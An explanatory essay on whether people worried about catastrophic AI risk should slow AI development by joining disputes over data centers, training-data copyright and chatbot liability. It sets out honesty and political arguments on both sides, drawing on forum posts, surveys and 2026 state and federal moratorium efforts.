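# Slowing AI through environmental, copyright and liability disputes: is it legitimate, and does it backfire?

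## Three disputes that could also slow AI

Since 2022, some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have looked for ways to slow it through disputes over the electricity and water that data centers use, the copyrighted works that companies train their models on, and the harm that chatbots do to their users. Most people in those disputes care about those issues themselves. Even people who think AI is dangerous disagree about whether someone with a different worry can honestly join them, and whether joining does any good.

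Safety advocates are people and groups who want limits on AI mainly because of catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed a public statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Safety advocates want to slow AI because developers are learning to make models more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, argued against using other people's disputes to slow AI, but granted that delay would leave more time to reflect, debate and experiment.

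### What frontier AI needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Barnett named computing power, data and algorithmic progress as its main inputs. Algorithmic progress is hard for outsiders to obstruct because it doesn't require zoning approval. Computing power, data and the legal freedom to sell the finished product are easier to obstruct, and an older body of law already governs each.

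Computing power comes from specialized chips, which need a building, a grid connection and usually water for cooling. The largest American technology companies have set aside $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers, according to Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026). The New Republic reported that the Texas grid operator was considering requests to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, more than five times the state's record peak, and that the governor's office attributed about 90 percent of it to planned data centers. Many of those projects will never be built, but any that are will need land-use approval, environmental permits and a grid connection whose cost may fall partly on other customers. Paper mills and power plants need roughly the same things, and people have fought over such permits for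 decades.

Training data is exposed to copyright claims because developers collect text and images in bulk from the internet, much of it under copyright and most of it without permission. In *AI needs better data than the law allows*, Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025) found that fewer than 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, carried a clear license for unrestricted use. This suggests how little data would remain if developers needed permission in advance. However, an image without a clear license does not necessarily infringe copyright, and American courts are still deciding how far training counts as fair use. Nguyen and Porter (2025) describe class actions by authors and artists as filling a gap left by Congress and regulators.

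A company may be liable if a product it sells injures people. Plaintiffs are now testing how that rule applies to chatbots, in cases over harms including injury to users and libel.

These disputes affect different stages of building and using a model. In training, a large cluster of chips runs for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users, and it continues for as long as people use the product. Copyright suits over training data concern training, while most claims by injured users arise from inference. A data center can do either, and Maine and New York both drafted their limits in megawatts, regardless of which one the chips are used for. Safety advocates worry most about training because new capabilities mostly come from it.

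An indirect restriction is a law, permit fight or lawsuit that people pursue on grounds other than catastrophic risk and that may also slow AI.

### The idea of a legal brake

The proposal to deliberately use such restrictions appeared in late 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum where people had debated catastrophic risk from AI for years. Artists were angry that OpenAI had trained its image generator, DALL-E 2, on their work, and a contributor asked whether people worried about AI safety should pay for the artists to sue. The argument was that if developers had to license their data, they would have much less of it and their models would be weaker. Lawsuits in the United States are expensive, so outside funding would make a favorable precedent more likely. The proposal drew on the example of Peter Thiel, the investor who had secretly financed the lawsuit that bankrupted the publisher Gawker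 Media.

The answers were mixed. One commenter thought that American courts would probably treat training as "transformative", which favors fair use, and that a licensing rule would help giant companies that could afford to pay. Another worried that a shortage of text might push developers toward systems that learn to pursue a goal by trial and error, which need less copied material but might be harder to control. A third objected on principle, saying that people who want to ban such models should push for a ban and that doing it indirectly was evil.

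A newcomer raised much the same idea that December in *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?* (2022), which suggested a rule against collecting data from anyone who had refused consent. Even if few people refused, keeping their data out would place some burden on developers, and this "could at least buy time". Barnett's essay followed on December 26, after a mass protest by digital artists on the portfolio site ArtStation. He wrote that friends of his had recently endorsed allying with the artists to slow AI. This is evidence that the idea was circulating among a fairly small set of people, not that there was a campaign.

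In 2023 the idea spread from copyright to harm. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, proposed a charity that would give people harmed by AI legal help in precedent-setting cases. It was modeled on the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which does this for internet freedom. The author wrote openly that, besides helping the injured person, the suits would scare off investors and new companies, give AI firms a bad name and make AI a worse investment.

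An enthusiastic commenter gave the strategy its best-known phrase, arguing that AI companies' legal "attack surface" is growing. (In computer security, the term means all the points at which an intruder might get in.) As AI systems become more general and are sold in more countries, they can break more laws, such as those on medical privacy or on practicing law or medicine without a license. A lawyer in the discussion objected to several of these examples. American health privacy rules, for instance, bind only certain kinds of organization, and a foreign judgment does little against a company with no assets in the country that issued it. Someone else said that a case against a company of Microsoft's size would cost millions of dollars and probably end in a quiet settlement. The lawyer also said that companies afraid of damages will come to define "safety" as avoiding whatever exposes them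 to the largest damages.

Later appeals stated both purposes together. *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a request for donations on the funding site Manifund, recommended lawsuits both to researchers who want to "restrict pathways to extinction" and to communities already harmed by the scraping of their data. A person who gives for both reasons has a mixed motive, which means acting for two or more reasons that they actually hold. A pretext is a reason that someone states to hide their real one. The Manifund request discloses both reasons to potential donors, though a judge who later hears a case they paid for may never see the appeal.

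### Data centers in 2026

The forum proposals were mostly about using the courts. By 2026 the dispute with the most political force was over data centers, and few of the people involved gave catastrophic risk as their reason for taking part.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area and 48 percent strongly opposed it. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. When a follow-up survey in April asked for reasons, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18 percent each. About one in five mentioned the local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining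 reasons were worries about AI itself.

The 71 percent figure seems to depend heavily on how the pollster asked the question. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey that also ended in March and found only 49 percent opposed. By July the center found 61 percent opposed, and that rise is better evidence that opinion changed than any comparison between the two pollsters. Most respondents are also judging a data center that nobody has proposed to build near them. An advisory firm's report, cited by Fortune, found that only 8 percent of people who oppose data centers live close to one.

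State legislatures began to act in the spring, and Maine came close to enacting the first statewide data center moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building new data centers. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. In her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she called a moratorium appropriate and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, that had strong local support. The legislature let the veto stand, and Mills set up an advisory council on data centers by executive order.

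New York went further on June 4, when its legislature passed a package that included a one-year halt to permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul issued her own moratorium on July 14 through Executive Order 62, which applies from 50 megawatts, roughly the average draw of 40,000 American homes. The Rockland County Business Journal expected her to veto the bill once she had issued the order.

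Hochul's order pauses one state agency's discretionary environmental permits for large data centers, as Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) explains. That is narrower than the news coverage suggested. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reported that no large data center could go up in the state for up to a year. The pause lasts until another agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. The order doesn't cover local permits or projects whose state applications were already complete, and MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* lists further exemptions for facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

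No other state had followed New York by early August, but cities and counties were acting much faster. By late July, at least 15 states had considered a pause and at least 100 localities had approved one, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also introduced a national moratorium in Congress. A week later, Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, while governors and state lawmakers remained hesitant about New York's example.

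Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3. Among the declared winners, 12 of 34 governors supported a ban or moratorium, as did 16 percent of 393 members of Congress, according to *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Another 62 percent of the members wanted regulation or conditions on development. Voters chose tighter control in 46 of the year's 47 local ballot measures on data centers, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on November 10, although it had no applications for large data centers.

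However, data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), and a politician who favors "regulation" may only want a fair electricity tariff. New York has still not settled the matter. On December 2, a bill with stringent rules for data centers was on its way to Hochul's desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026), a report from a rally for stricter rules.

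Safety advocates have reason to take an interest in opposition to data centers, because it could slow AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the chain of events that industry leaders fear: voters revolt, politicians compete to restrict construction, fewer data centers open, and AI companies run short of the computing power they need to improve their models. Brookings, however, expects that moratoria will not slow projects already under way.

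### The charges and the reply

Barnett's 2022 essay already contained most of the case against using these disputes to slow AI. He suspected that an alliance with the artists would be mildly dishonest, and he thought it would restrict the wrong things and might lock in bad rules. Critics now make three main charges. The first is that safety advocates act in bad faith when they talk about water or copyright but are really afraid of extinction. The second is that a permit fight or a copyright suit may do little to limit the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The third is that people who come to see the complaints about water as weak or opportunistic may also stop listening to the warnings about extinction.

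The main reply is that people who have lost something deserve redress, no matter who else gains from it. They include a household with a higher electricity bill, an illustrator whose work was used in a training set without payment, and a family whose child came to harm while using a chatbot. Redress here means compensation, repair or a rule that ends the harm.

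## The case against: dishonest and self-defeating

Some of the harshest criticism of this strategy comes from people who fear an AI catastrophe themselves and have no wish to protect AI companies from lawsuits or zoning boards. They think that safety advocates who fight over water or copyright will lose the trust they need to make the much stranger claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that the laws they help to pass could leave everyone less safe. The first worry is about honesty and the second is about politics, and a person could accept either one without the other.

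### Small facts and large claims

Andy Masley has worried about advanced AI since 2016, but most of his readers know him for disputing claims about how much water and electricity AI uses. Faster, Please!'s *A deep-dive on data centers* describes him as an independent writer supported by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also a large funder of AI safety work. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, he explained why a bestselling book had overestimated AI's water use by a factor of a thousand.

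People often ask him why he doesn't leave such errors alone, since they turn the public against AI companies. He answered in a 2026 essay that he called more speculative than his usual work. Anyone who says that machines may outthink humanity within a lifetime, and might then kill everyone, is asking for a lot of trust, he argued. Listeners know that people sometimes use extreme beliefs as an excuse to break ordinary rules, including the rule against lying. If a safety advocate repeats a false statistic about water, listeners can reasonably suspect that the advocate holds the extreme belief as such an excuse, or has stopped listening to counterarguments. They can't look up the claim about extinction, so they have to judge it partly by how careful the speaker is with claims they can check, like the one about water.

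Masley also thinks the tactic is disrespectful. He wants safety advocates to treat opponents of data centers as intelligent friends who have one question wrong. Giving a friend a number you know is false leads them to a position they might have rejected if you had told them the truth. One of his examples is a headline about taps running dry near a data center. A hurried reader would conclude that the center's cooling had used up the water, but the story was about its construction.

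Masley compares the situation to the 1930s. Someone who had heard of the neutron's discovery and worked out that nuclear weapons were possible could not have known in detail how the danger would unfold, and would have needed other people to catch their mistakes. If they had won followers by trickery, rivals with different theories would have had just as good an excuse to do the same. People would have split into hostile camps, each too invested in its own account to adjust when the weapons arrived. He thinks AI is at a similar stage and that he probably has many blind spots.

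Masley also expects bad statistics to attract people who are lazy about evidence or too committed to a side to question the numbers. He thinks they would be poor recruits for a movement whose main work is judging uncertain arguments. He objects only to using the water claims to recruit, and doesn't want to shun anyone who once believed them.

People drawn in by environmental arguments may also come to underestimate AI. Masley began writing on the subject after meeting many people who had never tried a chatbot because they thought it was terrible for the environment. By his comparison, a prompt uses about as much energy as ten Google searches or a few seconds of microwaving. He finds it hard to see how someone could consider that an outrageous waste and also believe the prompt had done something powerful. In his experience, people who accept the environmental claim often conclude that AI is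 stupid and useless, which leaves them little reason to fear it.

This is a good argument against lying, but Masley doesn't know of any safety group that does it. Most of the groups he knows will explain what is wrong with the water claims if asked, and nobody senior in AI safety has told him to keep quiet. His argument is therefore a warning, and it doesn't apply to people who oppose a data center for a true reason, such as that it would raise the neighbors' bills.

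It is harder to apply to a campaigner who knows that another protester's sign is wrong and says nothing. Masley thinks safety advocates should push back openly, because otherwise serious people will dismiss the fear of extinction as another rumor. He recalls a panelist asking whether effective altruists were just "hopping on the AI bandwagon" and says it was the most painful sentence he heard that year. A sympathetic reader commented on the essay that people make things up about effective altruists anyway, and that it is hard to show that honesty has helped. Masley argues from experience and doesn't try to measure how much a false statistic reduces trust.

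In *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer who takes extinction seriously, calls the alarm over water a moral panic, but sees it as only a symptom of a wider distrust of AI, technology companies and big money. He thinks correcting the facts changes few minds. If he is right, safety advocates who let the false numbers stand are risking their reputation for something that hardly affects public opinion.

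### Hiding the main reason

A campaigner whose statistics are all accurate can still mislead people about why they are campaigning. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe, both of the AI safety company Conjecture, called this habit among safety advocates cowardice.

Leahy and Gabe had discussed a halt to AI development with researchers, investors and politicians, and kept hearing the same reasoning. Many people thought it would be best to stop progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. But they also thought a halt was infeasible, and that saying they favored one would make them sound extreme and reduce their influence over more modest policies. So they promoted the modest policies and kept quiet about wanting a halt. Leahy and Gabe replied that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably leads other people to believe something false, whatever the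 intention.

Leahy and Gabe were writing about responsible scaling policies, under which a developer promises particular safeguards as its models become more capable. Safety advocates who privately wanted a halt praised these policies in public. Outsiders then told Leahy and Gabe that they were in the minority and that most of the field thought development could acceptably continue. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could describe a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. Advocates who kept quiet also made it harder for others to speak up.

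The same thing could happen at a hearing on a data center. If fifty people who fear extinction from AI talk only about electricity bills, officials will hear concern about bills and learn nothing about support for limits on frontier AI. A legislator who later proposes such limits can't cite those fifty people as supporters.

The most popular comment on the essay objected that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. The commenter also thought "lie" was a loaded word for what most people would call being misleading. Both points seem right, but they mainly defend the choice of policy. A safety advocate who wants a worldwide halt can honestly support a county moratorium, but it is dishonest to tell the county that water is their reason if it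 isn't.

Leahy and Gabe's rule therefore forbids concealment but allows alliances. Barnett took nearly the same position on the artists in 2022. He said he would not be very concerned if aligning with them only meant telling people that he agreed with delaying AI, but not for the artists' reason. A safety advocate who states their real reason can answer this objection. The critics need the political argument to show that joining is a mistake even for someone completely candid.

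### The weakest partner

Leicht (2026) made the fullest version of that argument in *Press Play To Continue*, a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their national moratorium in March 2026. The bill would ban data center construction until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", redistribute its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Leicht argued that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose it. In September 2025, Leicht had already warned safety advocates in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* against mobilizing popular forces that they could not control.

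Leicht thinks there is a lot to lose, because AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Researchers have made their breakthroughs at about the limit of what current chips can do, so progress still depends on large facilities that governments can find. Several private companies compete at the frontier, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. If a government stopped the industry and it started again somewhere else, those conditions might not return. Leicht acknowledges that this will be less reassuring to readers who think the present course leads to extinction.

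His argument about coalitions doesn't depend on that optimism. People who want to stop data centers worry about jobs, energy, the environment and the concentration of wealth, among other things. Nearly all of those causes have larger lobbies and more voters than catastrophic risk does. A bill needs the support of these larger groups to pass, so when its drafters have to choose between provisions, they will protect the ones those groups want. Safety advocates might get a pause without a ban on exporting chips. Or they might get obstacles to releasing new models but no limits on what a company does with them internally, and the company could keep developing more dangerous ones in private.

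Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, thought this was already happening. He called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, had accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". In primaries in North Carolina and California, safety advocates had ended up opposing progressives who gave little weight to extinction. These are anecdotes from one spring, but the partners were quarrelling before they had a bill with any chance of passing. (Hashim put this one's chances at virtually zero.)

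New York's moratorium also fits Leicht's prediction, because the study that Hochul ordered doesn't cover what the models inside the data centers can do. But this is weak evidence, since few people in New York had asked the state to study that.

### When partners mean different things

Coalitions can postpone such disagreements by using words that each member understands differently. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, called these coalitions "conflationary alliances" in his 2023 piece *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Over about ten years, he had asked people what they meant when they said they were conscious. From roughly thirty conversations, he remembered 17 kinds of answer, including introspection, feeling pleasure and pain, and being awake. More than 80 percent of the people seemed surprised to hear the others' answers, but nearly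 all agreed that consciousness was valuable.

Critch used the term "conflationary alliance" for a group that is larger because its members use one word for several things. "Conscious beings deserve protection" attracts everyone who values any of the 17 things his interviewees meant by "conscious". Members tend to resist defining the word, sometimes deliberately and sometimes from habit, because a definition would split the alliance. Critch's interviews were informal and he reported them from memory, but the idea doesn't depend on the exact count. He listed "safety" among other words in AI debates that may have the same problem.

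The moratorium provided an example within days. Sanders talked at length about AI causing human extinction when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez also used the word "existential", but Hashim noted that she applied it to immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. A listener could easily have thought they were making the same point. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes an earlier case in which people who feared extinction first called themselves "AI safety" advocates, and groups with smaller concerns then took over the name.

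Opposition to a particular building is less vulnerable to this, because neighbors with different reasons can still agree that nobody should build it. A demand like "pause until AI is safe" causes confusion because its supporters can agree on when the pause should start but not on when it should end. A resident might consider the matter settled once the company pays for its own power lines, while a safety advocate would want proof that people can control the systems.

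In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch wrote that big-tent politics tends to produce conflation but doesn't have to, so he doesn't reject all broad coalitions. He tries to avoid building alliances on conflation unless he is willing to say openly that their members may mean different things. The honesty argument led to a similar condition, but Critch's covers goals as well as motives.

Others think candor within the coalition would not be enough. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant said that most people they had talked to in AI safety favored using other concerns about AI to strengthen shared demands. Another replied that the policies that would substantially help are radical, such as an internationally negotiated pause, or a rule that no private individual may own more than eight of the chips that run AI. This commenter argued that voters and officials will accept such measures only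 if they roughly understand what companies are trying to build and why nobody knows how to control it, and that talking about other harms mostly distracts them. The commenter would feel differently if good policies were already politically feasible and lacked only a big enough coalition. This is one of the main points on which the two sides disagree, because voters angry about electricity can help pass a familiar kind of law but may not keep supporting an unfamiliar one.

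### Why half a pause could be worse than none

Leicht argues that an imperfect pause is the worst option, even though an imperfect law is still some progress in most areas of policy. If only the United States stops building, the chips, money and researchers will eventually gather outside American jurisdiction, possibly outside any democracy, and continue in countries that have learned from the American backlash. Preventing that would take a treaty that other countries could enforce. A single country that refused to join could attract the whole industry. It would have economic reasons to refuse, and standing up to an unpopular United States would be politically appealing.

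Leicht thinks American politicians won't wait for such a treaty. They can pass a domestic ban much faster, and they would like to campaign on it before the presidential primaries. Once a majority is ready to vote for the ban, he expects them to pass it and promise to deal with the difficult parts later. A domestic ban alone would move development abroad.

He contrasts this with an earlier fight in which a similarly mixed coalition resisted federal attempts to override state AI laws. He argues that the coalition worked because its members only had to agree on what they opposed. By the same reasoning, a broad alliance should be able to block a data center but struggle to write a law about frontier AI.

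Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to safety advocates he respects who support the movement against data centers. He thinks they are wrong "even on their own terms", because stopping construction in America would move it abroad rather than reduce it. Companies have already used the shortage of American sites to justify putting very large numbers of chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which he considers much worse than building in America.

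A partial restriction might also make AI harder to monitor. Training a frontier model currently requires a few enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat, and Masley considers this lucky because outsiders can tell roughly where training happens. If opposition to large sites pushed companies to spread their chips over many smaller ones, a government that later wanted to limit training would have a harder time finding it.

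Leicht and Masley disagree about the national bill, however. Masley expects state bans to delay AI developers by hours at most, because the buildings would go up elsewhere. But he says he could be badly wrong, mainly if the backlash led to a national moratorium with strict export controls that kept China from catching up. He thinks such a moratorium might be good policy. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which Leicht attacks, is a national moratorium with export controls, so it looks much like Masley's exception. Leicht replies that export controls don't stop supply chains from moving over time, or stop other countries from pooling the chips they already have. Hashim calls the bill's controls expansive but "at best a stopgap".

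Barnett had earlier applied the idea of a harmful half-measure to copyright. He imagined Congress allowing companies to train commercial models only on very permissively licensed works, such as those old enough to be in the public domain. Talking to such a model might be like talking to someone from 95 years ago. More seriously, researchers might lose data they needed for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

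A commenter replied that a data shortage's effect on alignment research matters only relative to its effect on research into more powerful AI, and asked for a plausible story in which alignment research would suffer more. Others offered partial answers. One pointed out that current models learn human values largely by imitating human writing, so a narrower range of writers could make them learn those values less well. Another thought that the data most useful for alignment, such as people's scores and direct feedback, was unlikely to be public anyway. The thread didn't settle the matter, and Barnett changed his essay's title to "Slightly against" to reflect his mixed feelings.

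Barnett also made an exception for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. Then, he wrote, there might be little else to do but help vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules, which would be "desperate, but sensible". In December 2022 he thought there was probably more time than that, but some forecasters now think there is less. In the spring of 2026, Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gave mid-2028 as his median date for when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI ones. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo falls within Barnett's exception. Leicht's objection would still apply, because having less time is no reason to pass a law that makes things worse.

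### A label for opponents

Even a bill that fails can do damage if people remember who supported it and why. A LessWrong contributor made this argument after Sanders announced his moratorium but before he introduced it. The contributor granted that Sanders had talked about the right things, including extinction, but argued that most people would associate a ban on data centers with water and electricity, because the public debate had been about those. Technology investors and officials who already disliked regulation could then describe AI safety as left-wing environmentalism in disguise. Later proposals to control the chips used for frontier AI would have to overcome that association before anyone considered their merits.

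The contributor also doubted that the ban would achieve much in exchange. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would spend their money on research or on preparing power supplies for when construction resumed. A year's freeze might delay frontier AI by months, and Sanders had no evident plan for using the extra time. The contributor still saw two possible good outcomes: the bill might make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail, or it might pass and delay the most important decisions until a more competent presidential administration was in office.

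Leicht explains why moderates might go further and condemn the bill. Most politicians want to appear to support AI's benefits while limiting its risks, and denouncing the moratorium is the easiest way to show that they aren't against technology. He thinks this is especially likely when an idea unites the populist left and right. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns, but Leicht sees little precedent for ideas shared by Sanders and Hawley passing the Senate, where such ideas need votes from many members who distrust both men.

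Supporters of the bill might answer that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable, which political scientists call a radical flank effect. Leicht replies that the effect needs moderates who want a milder version of the same thing, and that there are none. He writes that within hours of the bill's introduction, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman were rejecting the whole idea, with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". He expected any moderates who did borrow from the bill to take the popular worry about jobs and leave out the unpopular one about extinction.

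The midterms support only part of Leicht's argument. Most of the declared winners in Congress wanted to regulate data centers rather than ban them, so there are now plenty of moderates on the subject, and Leicht was too quick to rule them out. But such regulation need not limit what AI models can do, which fits his prediction that moderates would leave out the risk of extinction.

Leicht admits that someone was always going to propose something overreaching, and that serious policies need such a proposal as a contrast. His own plan starts with rules on transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It then adds a market of independent assessors under close government oversight, followed by narrow laws to fix the problems they find. Hashim shares much of his diagnosis but doubts that this kind of plan will work either. He considers it optimistic, "if not naive", to expect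 technical regulation with real force in the current political climate, and thinks joining the populists may be the only way to get the risk of extinction considered at all.

Masley is also less hostile to the protesters than his argument might suggest. He thinks the backlash leaves a lot of room for safety advocates to "build bridges with everyday people", as long as the advocates say what they actually believe.

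### The criticism from the left

People who care mainly about economic power have raised a similar objection. Holly Buck, an academic, wrote in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* that a moratorium would be a "massive strategic blunder for the Left". She describes blocking data centers as a tempting shortcut that uses the familiar methods of neighborhood opposition and red tape against problems as large as job loss and carbon emissions. Buck wants the public to have real control over how AI develops, and argues that moratoria won't provide it. She also expects them to concentrate wealth further, even though they are meant to do the opposite.

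Taylor and Levin (2026) reply to Buck in *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*. By their account, she thinks the movement would deny poor people the benefits of AI tools, and she sees its political variety as a weakness because its members don't share the same ultimate goals. The second point is very close to the worry about conflationary alliances, though Buck's priorities are quite different from those of the people who raise that worry.

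*The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, supports the movement but shares some of Buck's concern. AI companies hope to take over much of the work in fields such as law, teaching and medicine. According to the essay, they would rather argue about how quickly they can build than about how those fields should use their products or be protected from them. A campaign against data centers may therefore suit the companies better than it appears to.

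Jacobin also published the opposite view in *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), which agrees that a moratorium isn't the final goal but calls it the only leverage people have to force democratic control of AI. Taylor and Levin likewise ask how Buck would get companies to accept public control when their executives can deal directly with the president. They point out that the national bill would lift its ban once Congress passes laws to restrain the industry. But the bill never defines "safe" or "effective", as Hashim noted, so Congress could meet its terms with laws that did little to secure democratic control or reduce catastrophic risk.

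## The case for joining these disputes openly

The argument for joining starts from the fact that artists, workers and residents were already fighting AI companies for their own reasons, and would carry on without AI safety advocates. On this view, people who fear a catastrophe should help them, be open about why, and accept ways of slowing AI that they didn't design themselves.

### Communities that had already organized

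In 2023, during a week of debate about pausing AI, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued that many groups with aims other than preventing extinction were already organizing against particular harms from AI, though they often lacked money. The contributor listed creatives, data workers, journalists, veterans, product safety experts, AI ethics researchers and climate researchers. Some people had earlier doubted that such groups would do much to restrict AI, since they weren't trying to prevent extinction.

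The plan was to start with European creatives who objected to the mass copying of their work. Six class actions were under way in the United States but none in the European Union, where the contributor thought the law was more favorable. Later cases might use employment law on behalf of underpaid data workers, or environmental law against pollution from computing.

The contributor preferred courts to legislatures because existing laws were already in force, while a new one might take a year or two. Lobbyists can weaken a bill about catastrophic risk while legislators are drafting it, but a company that has been sued can only defend itself. A court also decides whether a particular company caused particular damage, which doesn't require settling the argument about extinction first. The model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever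 violations it could find while Congress debated the climate.

The contributor also hoped to calm a feud between people in AI safety and people who study AI's present harms, such as exploitation and discrimination. The second group resented how much money passed through AI safety while people already harmed by AI got little help. An unconditional donation to the artists might ease that resentment, though the contributor didn't expect the two groups ever to like each other.

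One reader pointed out that a lost lawsuit can set a precedent that makes the next one harder. The contributor agreed and called this a reason to prepare cases slowly. Another reader was happy to protest against AI companies and to ask governments for a moratorium, but thought nuisance lawsuits would persuade sympathetic employees that safety advocates weren't acting in good faith. The contributor answered that years of friendly relations had mainly helped the companies grow.

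A third reader asked what would happen if the allies won. Companies could pay royalties to artists, and governments could give displaced workers a basic income. That might satisfy most of these people, and the companies could keep building more powerful models. The contributor replied that artists want companies to ask for their consent, and that the ones he knew didn't want large models regurgitating their work at all. He may be right about what artists want, but a copyright case can easily end in a payment, and a company that can afford it can keep training.

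The same reader doubted that any of the cases would finish within a year, and thought extra money should go to a campaign for a global moratorium instead. The reader was right about the timing, at least. Three years later, American courts still haven't settled the fair use question.

### The coal plant

Another reader defended the plan with an analogy. Suppose an environmental group wants to stop a new coal power plant because of its carbon emissions. The developer hasn't obtained proper planning permission, and local residents, furious that the plant will ruin their view, are protesting and suing. The group doesn't care much about planning permission or views, and moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the residents but not the group. The reader thought it would still be "insane not to support the locals".

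The reasons were practical. Protests and lawsuits cost the developer money, delay the project and reduce public goodwill towards the developer. New sites are hard to find, so the developer may give up altogether. The residents do most of the work, and some of them may come to care about the climate. Protecting a nice view is also good, even if it isn't the group's priority.

This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, because nobody in the story has to lie. The environmental group can stand next to the residents with a sign about carbon without hurting the residents' case. The partners don't need to agree about energy policy, because they are asking only that nobody build this plant here. A safety advocate could act the same way at a data center hearing.

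The comparison with coal is a weaker answer to the objection that the tactic won't work. A coal plant's soot and carbon dioxide come out of the same smokestack, so idling the plant helps both its neighbors and the climate. A data center's water use has no such link to the abilities of the models inside it. As another participant in the discussion observed, an AI that runs on geothermal or nuclear power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. A company could recycle its cooling water, pay for its own power lines, muffle its fans, and still train the same model.

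A coal plant's local harms can also be fixed without fixing its global ones. A scrubber removes most of the sulfur dioxide from the smoke but leaves the carbon dioxide, so residents who were worried about their lungs might drop their opposition. This is much more likely with data centers, because most complaints about them can be remedied without reducing computing power. The alliance is therefore strongest while everyone is trying to stop a site and weakest when the company offers to negotiate.

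A data center can also serve people on another continent, while a coal plant has to connect to the grid its customers use. The reader's argument relied on the developer running out of sites, but Masley and Mowshowitz both expect that data centers would go somewhere else.

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, a critic of local data center bans suggested natural gas as a better comparison than coal. A new gas pipeline can help or harm the climate depending on what it replaces, so campaigners who oppose pipelines without a wider strategy can make a mistake. The critic thought a local data center ban could likewise have no effect on catastrophic risk, or increase it.

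The alliance's defender disagreed about what the residents wanted, arguing that they were also angry about lost jobs and the power of technology companies, and that they fought over data centers because they had some influence there. If so, better cooling won't end their opposition, and the alliance may survive a negotiation. Gallup's follow-up survey only partly supports this view, because respondents mentioned worries about AI itself much less often than practical complaints.

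### Alliances and side roads

By 2026, some professional organizers were making this case, and their argument was mostly about power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest that March outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people called for an end to the race to build more powerful AI. On the other side, a political fundraising network backed by venture capitalists and AI executives had reported raising more than $75 million.

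Alex McCoy leads work with the left at Humans First, an advocacy group. He told Transformer that AI safety relies only on persuasion and will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He argued that Congress will pass something about AI sooner or later, and that the groups that have organized by then will decide what is in it. He thinks a movement should give a central place to the people a problem hurts most, because they will fight the hardest. In the case of AI, they might be graduates who can't find work or women humiliated by fake sexual images, few of whom have any connection to AI safety.

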